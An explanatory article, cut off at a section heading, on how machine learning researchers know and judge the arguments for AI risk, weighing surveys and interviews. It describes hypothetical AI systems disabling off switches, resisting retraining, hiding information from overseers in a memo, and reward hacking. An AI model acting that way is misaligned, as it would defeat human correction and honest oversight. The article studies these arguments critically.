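# What machine learning researchers know of the arguments for AI risk, and how they respond to them

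## The core arguments for AI risk and what counts as knowing them

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written out by a programmer. Its researchers built the AI systems now in wide use, and they disagree about how dangerous more capable ones would be. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the field's most prominent scientists, have warned that advanced AI could endanger human civilization. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the estimates of two experts: the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, puts it at effectively zero.

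Those are the views of people who have argued about the question in public for years. It is harder to learn what the rest of the profession has heard of the arguments and thinks of them. Since 2016 several groups have studied the views of machine learning researchers, usually people with papers at major conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Some sent out questionnaires, some held long interviews, and some gave researchers a text to read and compared their views before and after. The results are often quoted as single figures, which are easy to misread. A percentage of researchers who "know about" AI risk may come from a question about one technical term, while a percentage who "take it seriously" may come from a question about the odds of human extinction. Readers need some knowledge of the argument itself to tell such figures apart.

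### The core risk case

The argument holds, in brief, that highly capable AI systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend, resist correction, and so cause a catastrophe. *Core risk case* is a convenient name for it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts the argument but sets it out carefully, borrowing six claims about the world by 2070 from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith:

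1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people in ways that matter greatly.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
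6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

Much depends on what *agent* means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses it for a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve its goals. Tarsney considers it an open question whether every sufficiently capable system must be an agent. But developers have a commercial reason to make agents, because a system that carries out complex plans unsupervised can substitute for paid labor. They already build such systems out of language models. A user states an objective, the model draws up a plan, and surrounding software executes the plan and feeds the results back to the model.

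The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. Designers cannot write down exactly what they value, so in training they reward a stand-in, which can differ from their real aim. Thorstad recounts a case in which designers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is sound. One that had learned to open chests with keys also learned to collect keys for their own sake, and it ignored the chests when there were many keys around. Engineers may miss either fault because they still have trouble reading a large system's goals from its internal workings, and because a system with goals that people would reject has a reason to conceal them.

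These cases come from simple systems and did no harm. Researchers disagree about how much such failures grow as systems become more capable, and many of their objections concern this question.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's level of intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it could have. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends, so a system could be highly intelligent while its only aim was to calculate the digits of pi. The thesis answers a common first objection, that a clever enough machine would notice that its goal was foolish. It does not address which combinations engineers are likely to produce.

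### Instrumental convergence

The argument so far gives a reason to expect that some systems will have unintended goals, but most unintended goals sound harmless. The argument that they could lead to dangerous behavior rests on instrumental convergence. This is the claim that agents with very different final goals, which they pursue for their own sake, tend to share subgoals that are means to those goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

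Suppose a household robot has the task of fetching coffee. If it stays on, it succeeds 95 percent of the time, but there is a 20 percent chance that someone will switch it off along the way, so its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 percent. Disabling the switch before it sets out raises that to 95 percent. If the robot chooses between plans only by how likely they are to get the coffee, it will disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death and no ill will. The two plans would rank the same way if the task were posting a letter or playing chess.

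The computer scientist Steve Omohundro first stated the idea in full in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which was published in conference proceedings in 2008. He called the shared subgoals "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a talk in March 2008, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it will try to prevent anyone from unplugging it. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources.

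Bostrom's 2012 paper supplied the name "instrumental convergence" and the wording that later writers quote most. He wrote that certain intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. He credited Omohundro with the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. His example was that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the wider case at length. The 2022 interviews with machine learning researchers used the term "instrumental incentives" for the same reasoning.

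Tarsney has since given the claim a mathematical form. A utility function *u* represents the agent's final goals by assigning each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the agent follows the strategy with the highest expected value of *u*. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws *u* at random from a distribution that favors no outcome over any other and excludes no region of possible utility assignments. Roughly, a subgoal is convergent if an agent with such a *u* is more likely than not to have reason to pursue it. Power passes this test in several versions. But this is of limited use for predicting an agent's behavior, because it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives the agent more power without knowing its goals. The prediction is firmer for an agent with a real prospect of absolute or near-absolute power.

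Omohundro and Bostrom both named exceptions. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro mentions "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, to which the reasoning does not apply, though he thinks them irrelevant to most real systems. Bostrom noted that software which can duplicate itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. Such a system has more reason to protect its goal, which matters for correction because engineers who find a fault can shut the system down or retrain it, and retraining may change its goals. If the owner of a coffee-fetching robot reprograms it to make tea, it will stop fetching coffee, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change.

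A weak system that resists correction is a nuisance, but Tarsney describes several ways in which a system more capable than any human could be disastrous: it could gain power and leave humanity with none, achieving its final goal could be ruinous, or its best means of gaining power could include removing the people who might threaten it. Good conduct beforehand would offer limited reassurance, because the system might behave well only while doing so serves its goal. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, for example, cooperates only until it expects to get more digits by doing otherwise.

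Instrumental convergence does not by itself establish that an agent will pursue power, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity, because agents can have several goals and may refuse to sacrifice the rest for one, as Thorstad argues. It also does not establish that designers will fail to train the tendency out, or that a system that kept it would be capable enough to succeed. Tarsney treats these two claims as separate premises that each need their own defense.

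### Four things a study can measure

A person can know an argument of this length in several ways. The least demanding is recognition, where a respondent reports having heard of a term. Field measured this on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well", with terms including "the AI alignment problem" and "instrumental convergence". Even the top rating is the respondent's own estimate, and the scale can understate what people know as well as overstate it. Someone who read Omohundro's paper in 2008 and nothing since could honestly report never having heard of "instrumental convergence", a phrase Bostrom introduced four years later.

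Considering the argument, under whatever name, means following its reasoning from premises to conclusion and forming some view of it. Questionnaires seldom measure this directly. Including *instrumental convergence* in a list of terms tests whether people remember the phrase. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes closer. It reports a survey in which the organizers of a public debate at Harvard asked their audience how much they had previously heard or read about "arguments that advanced AI … could pose an existential risk", with five possible answers from "Nothing at all" to "Expert level". This question still measures exposure more than thought. Interviewers can explain the argument on the spot and ask for a response, but that response may be a first reaction.

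A researcher may also judge the argument valid. Philosophers call an argument valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true, but researchers in an interview use the word more loosely, to mean that the argument seems right to them. People can understand the argument without agreeing with it in this sense. Omohundro recalled in 2016 that his nine-year-old nephew understood the switch-off argument and explained it to friends, while adults at some of his lectures stood up "red in the face" to shout objections. This is an advocate's recollection, and he does not say how many of the objectors had followed the reasoning and found a flaw in it. Agreeing that AI risk deserves concern also does not show that someone accepts the argument. Field asked respondents whether "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and a person who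 worries only about criminals using AI can say yes.

Assigning a probability to catastrophe comes last. The Harvard organizers adapted their question from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a series that the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. Respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question doesn't specify a cause, so two respondents may both answer 10 percent when one is thinking of a power-seeking machine and the other of a war that AI made easier to start.

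A hypothetical researcher trains software to read medical scans and has never come across the phrase "instrumental convergence". Some years ago, a colleague's game-playing program learned to pause the game forever whenever it was about to lose, and over lunch she and the colleague worked out what a far more capable program might do about its off switch. She found the reasoning sound and still does. When someone shows her Carlsmith's six claims and asks how likely each is, given that the ones before it hold, she says 60 percent every time. Multiplied together, her answers give a probability of just under 5 percent that all six claims are true.

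A surveyor who tested only whether she knew the vocabulary would class her as uninformed. An interviewer who presented the argument to her would record that she accepts it, and an analyst who saw only her final percentage might take her for a skeptic. All three would have reported her answers correctly. If she also feared that a government would misuse AI, she would give a higher probability of extinction, but her opinion of the core case for AI risk would not change.

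### The main studies

The largest body of evidence is the AI Impacts series of surveys. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round and lists the three before it. The questions have changed little. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that its questions were almost identical to those of 2022, so answers can be compared over time. Vael Gates's 2022 interviews reached far fewer people but let them explain their views. Field later drew on 42 of the transcripts to write the statements in his own survey, which he emailed to 1,090 people.

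For the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London asked researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the replies by hand. The replies show what people think of first, which is none of the four things above; someone who knows the core risk case well may still mention disinformation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts gives its judgments over several rounds. The panel estimated the probabilities of 24 risks, including environmental harm and unemployment, over the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" there could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a threshold far below human extinction, so its percentages and those of AI Impacts measure different things.

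| Study | Fieldwork | Respondents | Number who answered | Which of the four it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI (AI Impacts) | 2016 | Authors at top AI venues | 352 | Chiefly probability |
| Same series | 2022 | Authors at top AI venues | 738 | Chiefly probability |
| Same series | 2023 | Authors at top AI venues | 2,778 | Chiefly probability |
| Same series | 2024 | Authors at top AI venues | 1,580 | Chiefly probability |
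| Gates's interviews | February–March 2022 | Mostly researchers with NeurIPS or ICML submissions | 97 | Recognition; judging valid |
| Field | Undated; published 2025 | Mostly academic AI researchers, with some engineers and AI safety researchers | 111 | Recognition; judging valid, in part |
| UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation | Before March 2026 | AI researchers in more than 90 countries | Over 4,000 | None directly |
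| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Late 2025 | International AI experts | 272 | Probability, for 24 separate risks |

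## Questionnaires on which ideas researchers have heard of

Two questionnaires asked machine learning researchers how familiar they were with AI safety or its concepts. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, described AI safety research in a sentence, gave three examples of it, and asked people to rate their familiarity with it. Field gave respondents a list of technical terms and asked how well they knew each one. Almost all of Zhang and colleagues' respondents had at least heard of AI safety, while 63 percent of Field's had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. These results are compatible, because a researcher can know a good deal about AI safety in a broad sense without having come across the core argument for AI risk.

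### Familiarity with AI safety in 2019

In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers who had published papers at the 2018 NeurIPS or ICML conferences or taken part in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. They offered a $250 gift card to one respondent in ten, chosen by lottery. 524 people (17 percent) completed at least part of the questionnaire, most of which dealt with other subjects, such as military uses of AI and trust in technology companies.

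Respondents first read that AI safety research tries to make AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. The examples were making algorithms interpretable to humans, helping systems cope with unfamiliar data or inputs designed to fool them, and matching a system's behavior to its operator's true intentions. Respondents then rated their familiarity on a slider from 0 ("not familiar at all", as when someone hears of the concept for the first time) to 4 ("very familiar", as when someone has worked on it).

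| Familiarity with AI safety research | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (not familiar at all) | 8 | 3% |
| 1 | 71 | 25% |
| 2 | 90 | 32% |
| 3 | 72 | 25% |
| 4 (very familiar) | 42 | 15% |
| No answer | 1 | Under 1% |

The percentages describe 284 people, a little over half of those who took the survey. Their average rating was 2.2, near the middle of the scale. Researchers in industry (2.31) and in universities (2.22) hardly differed. People with a first degree from an American university averaged 2.48 and people with one from a Chinese university 1.98. Those groups had only 56 and 42 members, though, and with groups that small, chance could produce a gap almost as large.

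These ratings are hard to use as a measure of familiarity with the core risk case because the definition is so broad. It includes interpretability and robustness, which were established topics at the conferences where these researchers published. Someone who had spent three years making image classifiers harder to fool could honestly choose 4 without having considered whether an AI system might resist shutdown. And because Zhang and colleagues asked about safety *research*, someone who had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* closely but no technical papers might have chosen 1.

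The example about an operator's true intentions comes closest to the core risk case, since it amounts to the alignment problem. But the definition includes neither resistance to correction nor catastrophe, and the core case depends on both.

The 2016 AI Impacts survey defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their abilities, and its examples included research on long-term existential risks. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the definition for their 2019 survey after consulting AI safety researchers, and none of their three examples concerns existential risk. They found that 68 percent of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority than it had at the time, up from 47 percent in 2016, but they warn that the new definition may have contributed to the increase. If so, some respondents in 2019 were supporting more work on reliable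 software, which is easier to support than work on preventing human extinction.

The survey is still good evidence that, by late 2019, few of the authors who replied were entirely new to the subject in its broad sense. Fewer researchers have heard of narrower terms. In *analyze transcripts*, a study of Gates's 2022 interviews with researchers, 76 percent had heard of AI safety but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment.

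### Field's list of terms

Field asked about individual concepts. About 1,090 people received the survey, most of them authors of NeurIPS papers. The others included about 100 doctoral students in machine learning, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn connections, and members of the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, a research program that also funded the study. All participants had taken graduate-level courses in machine learning or worked in it professionally for at least a year.

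The list had eight terms, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Field took the safety terms from two literature reviews and the others from Stanford courses. Besides the alignment problem and instrumental convergence, the safety terms were:

- *scalable oversight*, which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than the people supervising them;
- *coherent extrapolated volition*, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and had more time to reflect.

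The other half of the list began with machine learning algorithms in general and then became more specialized:

- *logistic regression* is a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an email is spam;
- *empirical risk minimization* means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training examples;
- a *Markov random field* represents many uncertain quantities as a network in which each depends directly only on its neighbors, as the pixels of an image might.

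Respondents chose among five answers: "Never heard of it", "Heard of it", "Know a little", "Know a fair amount" and "Know it well". The published results combine the two lowest answers, and for the safety terms they also combine the two highest.

| Term | Never heard of it or only heard of it: all respondents | Never heard of it or only heard of it: academics | Know a fair amount or know it well: all respondents |
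|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 63% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 80% | 8% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% | Not given |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 0% | Not given |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43% | 26% | Not given |
| Markov random fields | 41% | 44% | Not given |

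Almost all respondents claimed some knowledge of logistic regression, so their answers about the safety terms do not just reflect modesty. Field also tried to match the safety and machine learning terms for difficulty. Scalable oversight, instrumental convergence and empirical risk minimization were meant to be familiar mainly to people in the relevant area, while coherent extrapolated volition and Markov random fields were meant to be highly specialized. At both levels, respondents knew the machine learning term better. The difference was largest among academics, of whom 70 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence and 26 percent had at most heard of empirical risk minimization.

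The alignment problem is an exception among the safety terms. Two thirds of respondents knew at least a little about it, roughly as many as knew something about standard graduate course topics such as empirical risk minimization (57 percent) and Markov random fields (59 percent).

Of the terms on the list, only the alignment problem and instrumental convergence belong to the core risk case. Scalable oversight is a line of research into possible solutions, and coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal about what goal an AI system should have. A person could follow and accept every step of the core risk case without having heard of either, so the figure of 77 percent is weak evidence of how many researchers know the argument. Field also left out *reward hacking*, the usual name for what happened when the watering agent put a bucket over its head. Machine learning researchers might well have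 recognized that term more often, because the fault turns up in their own experiments.

With 111 respondents, chance alone makes the percentages uncertain. The usual 95 percent margin of error for the figure of 21 percent is

1.96 × √(0.21 × 0.79 / 111) ≈ 0.076,

or about 8 points either way, giving a range from 13 to 29 percent. For the 63 percent who had at most heard of instrumental convergence the margin is about 9 points, so the range is 54 to 72 percent. The academics were a smaller group, and their 70 percent has a margin of about 12 points.

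These calculations assume a random sample, but Field's sample was not random. About nine in ten of the people who received the survey did not answer it, and most of the AI safety researchers came from the invitations to ERA fellows. Safety researchers made up 9.3 percent of the people who gave their occupation. The published percentages for occupation fit a total of 86 people better than 111, which would mean eight were safety researchers. About 23 respondents, or 21 percent, said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. If all eight safety researchers were among them, the share among everyone else was about 15 percent.

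### The claim that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence

People usually misstate what the survey's best-known number measures. Field wrote in the abstract that only 21 percent of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, and wrote almost the same in the discussion. But in the results section, 21 percent is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well, the two highest of the five answers.

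The correct share of respondents who had heard of instrumental convergence must be higher than 37 percent. If 63 percent gave one of the two lowest answers, the other 37 percent knew at least a little about it. An unknown number of the 63 percent had heard of it too, because "Heard of it" was one of those two answers.

Field does not report how the 63 percent divides. The paper's conclusion describes participants who had "never heard of" terms such as instrumental convergence as less concerned about AI, but does not give their number. For illustration, an even split would mean that about two thirds of all respondents had heard of the term, but the true figure could be well above or below that. Field makes the same mistake about coherent extrapolated volition in the discussion, writing that 8 percent had heard of it when the table implies that at least 23 percent had.

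Other writers have repeated the error. The description of The Right Questions' *The Builders Are Racing Blind* (2026), a policy podcast episode, states that only 21 percent of the experts "had ever heard of" instrumental convergence. The word "ever" makes the claim stronger than the abstract's. Listeners could conclude that the other 79 percent had never heard of the term, although at least 16 percent of respondents knew a little about it.

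Intelligibberish's *The Dunning-Kruger Apocalypse*, a blog post about the same survey, works from the table instead of the abstract but still misreads some of the figures. It reports that 37 percent were "familiar" with instrumental convergence, which is fair if familiarity means knowing at least a little. But it also says that 77 percent "had never encountered" coherent extrapolated volition, when that figure combines people who had never heard of it with those who had heard of it but knew no more. It says that 42 percent "understood" scalable oversight, but that figure includes everyone who knew at least a little about it.

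Of the respondents, 21 percent said they knew a fair amount about instrumental convergence or knew it well, 16 percent said they knew a little, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. This suggests that most respondents had not studied the concept under that name, but the figures do not support the popular claim that the term was unknown to four in five of them.

### Knowing the name and knowing the idea

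It is harder to say how many researchers knew the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, because people can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Field's results for empirical risk minimization show how large this problem may be. Empirical risk minimization means training a model by adjusting it until its average error on the training examples is as small as possible, as much of modern machine learning does. Although all respondents had studied machine learning at graduate level or worked in it, 43 percent had at most heard of the term. Some of them may have known the practice but not the theory that goes with the name, but it is very unlikely that all of them were unfamiliar with the practice.

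The same could be true of instrumental convergence, and another of Field's questions gives some evidence that it is. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" before and after reading a short passage about AI. Before reading it, 51 percent agreed, so the passage cannot explain their agreement.

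Only 37 percent of respondents knew even a little about instrumental convergence. Even if all of them agreed with the statement, another 14 percent of respondents must have expected self-preservation in advanced AI while knowing, at most, the concept's name. The true share was probably higher, because some people who know the concept reject its conclusion. This estimate assumes that the same people answered both questions, which may not be exactly right, since some dropped out along the way.

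Occupation made little difference here. On a scale from 1 to 5, academics averaged 3.35, people in industry 3.36, and safety researchers, who knew the safety vocabulary far better, 3.71. The sample included so few safety researchers that their higher average may be due to chance.

Field lists self-preservation among the survey's points of consensus, which is too strong for a figure of 51 percent with a margin of error of about 9 points. More basically, agreeing with the statement is a poor test of whether someone knows the argument. Someone could agree without having thought about instrumental reasons at all, perhaps because they expect AI systems to pick up human instincts from human writing, or generally assume that powerful machines will turn out like the ones in films.

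The wording might also lead careful readers of Bostrom's paper to disagree with the statement even if they accept instrumental convergence. "Spontaneously emerge" suggests an urge that appears by itself, and Bostrom objected even to the word "drive" for that reason. The 51 percent therefore includes some people who had never considered the argument and leaves out some who accepted it. It is evidence that a belief close to the argument's conclusion was common among people who did not know the term, but it does not show how many of them reached that belief by reasoning.

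Respondents' own words are more informative, though there are few of them. Field asked what they considered the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI and published a selection of the replies. One person answered, "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly", rejecting in plain language the same assumption that the example of the coffee-fetching robot calls into question. Another, who had evidently thought about the premise that highly capable systems will be agents, challenged it directly by arguing that intelligence and autonomy are independent and that current language models have no objectives of their own. The published replies do not include the writers' familiarity ratings, so it is impossible to tell whether either would have recognized the phrase "instrumental convergence".

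### Asking about arguments instead of terms

A questionnaire could avoid much of this difficulty by asking about the argument in plain language. The most recent survey to do something similar is the one of the Harvard audience in March 2026, with its question about earlier exposure to arguments for existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the answers of the 89 people who completed the questionnaires both before and after the event:

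- 10 chose "Expert level" (11 percent);
- 32 chose "A great deal" (36 percent);
- 31 chose "A moderate amount" (35 percent);
- 15 chose "A little" (17 percent);
- 1 chose "Nothing at all" (1 percent).

More than four in five had thus encountered the arguments to at least a moderate extent. But this provides almost no evidence about machine learning researchers, because the respondents had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and there may have been few machine learning researchers among them. Only eight were faculty members or other academic researchers in any subject. Another 23 worked in a scientific field outside universities, and the organizers did not ask which field.

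The wording is more useful than the numbers, because people can answer the question accurately without knowing any technical terms. But the question covers every argument for existential risk at once, so a person who had read a great deal about AI-designed pathogens and nothing about power-seeking machines could choose "A great deal". The organizers also asked it only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed people's impression of how much they had known beforehand.

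Researchers can also use scenarios to avoid relying on vocabulary. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) uses them alongside direct questions to study how aware technology students are of AI risks in general. For the core risk case, a researcher could describe the coffee-fetching robot in three or four sentences, stop before the conclusion, and ask what the robot has reason to do about its off switch. The researcher could then ask whether the respondent had come across this reasoning before. The answers would distinguish people who already knew the argument, people who could work it out on the spot, and people who knew only the term.

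No survey of machine learning researchers appears to have done this, and none since Field's appears to have measured their familiarity with the arguments at all. Estimates of how many researchers know the terms used in the core case for AI risk therefore depend heavily on one sample of 111 people, and there is no comparable estimate of how many know the argument itself.

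## The 2022 interviews with 97 machine learning researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates explained the arguments for two steps of the core case for AI risk to nearly all of them in plain language, so they didn't need to know the vocabulary, and asked what they thought. More than half called each argument valid at some point in the conversation, but some of the same people also called it invalid.

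### How Gates ran the interviews

Gates drew 92 of the interviewees from people with submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS or ICML conferences and added five on recommendation. *Interviews*, the project's summary page, calls the 92 "randomly selected", but that fits the invitations better than the people who accepted. Gates recalled that the response rate was usually below 5 percent, and thought this had tilted the sample toward friendly, sociable people who had time to talk or wanted the payment. The invitation asked for researchers' views on AI and the future of the field without mentioning AI safety, so few people can have accepted or refused because of their opinion of AI safety.

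Most interviewees were young academics. Their median age, estimated from when they finished their first degree, was 30. They included 38 doctoral students and three full professors. Eighty-seven of the 97 were men, and 57 worked in the United States.

*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which Gates wrote to accompany the first 11 transcripts, describes paid Zoom conversations of 40 to 60 minutes. Gates usually began with the interviewee's own work, moved on to the benefits and risks of AI, and then asked what the world would look like in 50 years or more. After briefly describing recent progress, Gates asked whether there would ever be systems general enough to do the mental work of every current human job, and if so, when. Gates then presented the two arguments. Gates also asked whether the interviewee had heard of AI safety and AI alignment, would work on alignment, and had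 changed their mind about anything.

Gates did not always follow this order. *Interview with David Duvenaud*, an early interview, starts with questions about motivation that Gates dropped from later ones. Gates also skipped questions when time was short or when an interviewee seemed unlikely to welcome them, so the number of answers varies by question.

Gates explained the alignment problem with the example of a "CEO AI" whose owner tells it to maximize profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Engineers struggle to turn such wishes into mathematical goals that a machine can optimize, and may still struggle in the future. The interviewee then judged the argument that, because of this difficulty, very capable AI will end up pursuing something other than "exactly what their designers intended", which would be dangerous.

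To introduce the argument about instrumental incentives, Gates added a safeguard to the story of the CEO AI, in which people must approve its big plans based on a one-page memo. The system notices that they shut it down when the memo contains certain information, so it leaves that information out, even though nobody has given it a wish to survive. The argument was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or restricting how they pursue their goals, which would be dangerous too.

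Both arguments are more modest than the core risk case. Neither includes extinction or a loss of human control, and a CEO AI could be dangerous merely by ruining its company. They correspond roughly to two of Carlsmith's six claims: that systems with the right goals will be hard to build, and that some systems with the wrong goals will seek power. Each argument combines a prediction with a judgment. For example, someone might agree that a system will never do exactly what its designers intended, since little software does, and still see no danger in small deviations.

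### What the interviewees had heard of

Gates was able to sort 96 people's answers on whether they had heard of each term into yes or no by hand. About 73 of them (76 percent) had heard of AI safety, and about 39 (41 percent) had heard of AI alignment. According to Gates, the five recommended researchers had thought about alignment far more than most. If all five were among the 39, about 37 percent of the conference sample had heard of AI alignment.

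A reader of *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* commented that many AI researchers were well aware of the arguments and had read at least part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Gates replied that most interviewees from the conference sample had not heard of AI alignment or thought much about the world 50 years ahead.

The figure of 41 percent who had heard of AI alignment may be slightly too high. In at least one interview, Gates talked about getting an AI to be "aligned" with a person a few minutes before asking about the term, which could make it seem familiar to someone who hadn't heard it before. The 76 percent who had heard of AI safety took it to mean a wide range of things, as did respondents to the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues.

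Researchers in computer vision, who build systems that interpret images, were the least likely to have heard of AI safety. Researchers in reinforcement learning, who train systems by rewarding them for good results, were more likely than others to have heard of both AI safety and AI alignment. Senior researchers were more likely than junior ones to have heard of alignment.

### Judgments of the two arguments

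Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang read the interview transcripts and tagged the answers, and Maheen Shermohammed analyzed the tags, according to the post announcing the *AI Risk Discussions website*. A person's answer could receive several tags, because people changed their minds or answered differently as they thought aloud.

| | Alignment problem | Instrumental incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Gave some response | 95 | 91 |
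| Called the argument valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Responded but never called it valid | 40 | 36 |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |
| No answer | 2 | 6 |

Some people gave both verdicts on the same argument. For the alignment problem, 55 people said "valid" at some point and 58 said "invalid". That is 113 verdicts from 95 people, so at least 18 people gave both, and at most 37 called the argument valid without ever calling it invalid. For instrumental incentives, at least 15 people gave both verdicts and at most 40 only ever called the argument valid.

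Shermohammed counted anyone who had ever said "valid" as accepting an argument. By that rule, 58 percent of those who responded accepted the alignment argument and 60 percent accepted the instrumental incentives argument. If a single "invalid" had counted as rejection instead, the shares would have been at most 39 and 44 percent. The researchers were divided under either rule, but only the first shows a majority accepting the arguments. The tags do not show which verdict came last, so neither rule can establish what people believed by the end of the interview.

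The core case for AI risk depends on both arguments, and fewer people accepted both. Among the 68 academics who answered both questions, 44 percent called each argument valid at some point. The share among industry researchers was slightly lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People who rejected the arguments often expected designers to choose safer goals or human oversight to catch the problem.

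The tagging also adds uncertainty. Gates helped Huang and corrected some tags but did not check them all. The tagging was not blind either, so the taggers' knowledge of the project, or of an interviewee's other answers, could have influenced how they classified doubtful cases.

### Hearing the argument for the first time

The transcripts contain many doubtful cases. *Interview with cvgig*, titled with a code to keep the interviewee anonymous, records Gates's conversation with a computational neuroscientist on March 24, 2022. The neuroscientist named government surveillance and military targeting as risks of AI and thought that general AI was more than 50 years away. The neuroscientist also thought that current systems worked well only within narrow limits and that researchers did not understand what the systems had learned.

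About 24 minutes in, Gates finished describing the CEO AI and asked about the alignment argument. The neuroscientist answered, "Oh, I completely agree," but then gave an explanation that only partly matched that argument. Gates had described a machine that fails to do what its designers intend, while the neuroscientist doubted that a company or a society could ever agree on what to intend, and thought a CEO AI might just become a tool for controlling people. Gates returned to the alignment argument, suggesting that it could be hard to align a system even with one person. The neuroscientist agreed with this too, and added that a great many problems could result if people had only limited feedback to guide a system they did not understand.

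The neuroscientist objected more to the story of the memo, replying that everything depended on the objective and that it was "pretty ridiculous" that anyone would tell a CEO robot to maximize profit instead of people's happiness. But the neuroscientist then said that simple objectives produce bad results in large, complex systems, citing Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. The neuroscientist also pointed out that tiny changes to an image can already make a neural network misread it completely, and said that a larger system would have many more ways to go wrong. A tagger could reasonably have marked this answer valid, invalid or both.

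Gates asked about the terms only at this point. The neuroscientist had heard of AI safety and connected it with AI ethics, but had not heard of AI alignment. Gates explained that misreading an image is a different problem from a capable planner acquiring power and working against the people trying to stop it, and that some consider the second problem an existential risk. The neuroscientist agreed that failures would be much worse in a general system that dealt with people over long periods, but did not discuss the idea of a machine working against its makers. By the end of the interview, the neuroscientist had agreed with Gates several times but reported no change of mind.

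Thirty of the 55 people who called the alignment argument valid had never heard of AI alignment. Some of them may have already believed something similar and only learned the name for it in the interview, as the neuroscientist's worries about poorly understood systems suggest. Others were judging an argument they had first heard seconds earlier.

David Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, had already read several AI safety researchers and described himself as a "hanger-on" in their community. Before explaining either argument, Gates asked about his hopes and worries for AI, and Duvenaud brought up machines that make themselves more powerful in a runaway process. He compared humanity's prospects with those of monkeys, whose future now depends on a slightly smarter species with slightly different aims. Duvenaud had formed his opinion long before the interview,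 so it was not a response to what Gates told him.

Gates was not neutral and ran the interviews in a way that would tend to increase agreement, though 58 people still called the alignment argument invalid. When the neuroscientist asked at the end what the interview was for, Gates mentioned being part of the AI alignment community. Gates had also praised the neuroscientist at one point for being "ahead of the game" about human values. Interviewees who were enjoying a paid conversation with a friendly colleague had some reason to be agreeable. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* recommends the transcripts to people who want to do outreach, and Gates suggests there that a friendly manner and signs of professional status make researchers more open to discussion.

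The people who analyzed the answers were also taking part in the debate. They built the *AI Risk Discussions* website partly for others to forward to technical researchers, and it includes counterarguments to common objections. But 83 of the 97 interviewees let the project publish their anonymized transcripts, so a skeptic can tag most of the interviews again and compare the results.

### Differences between research fields

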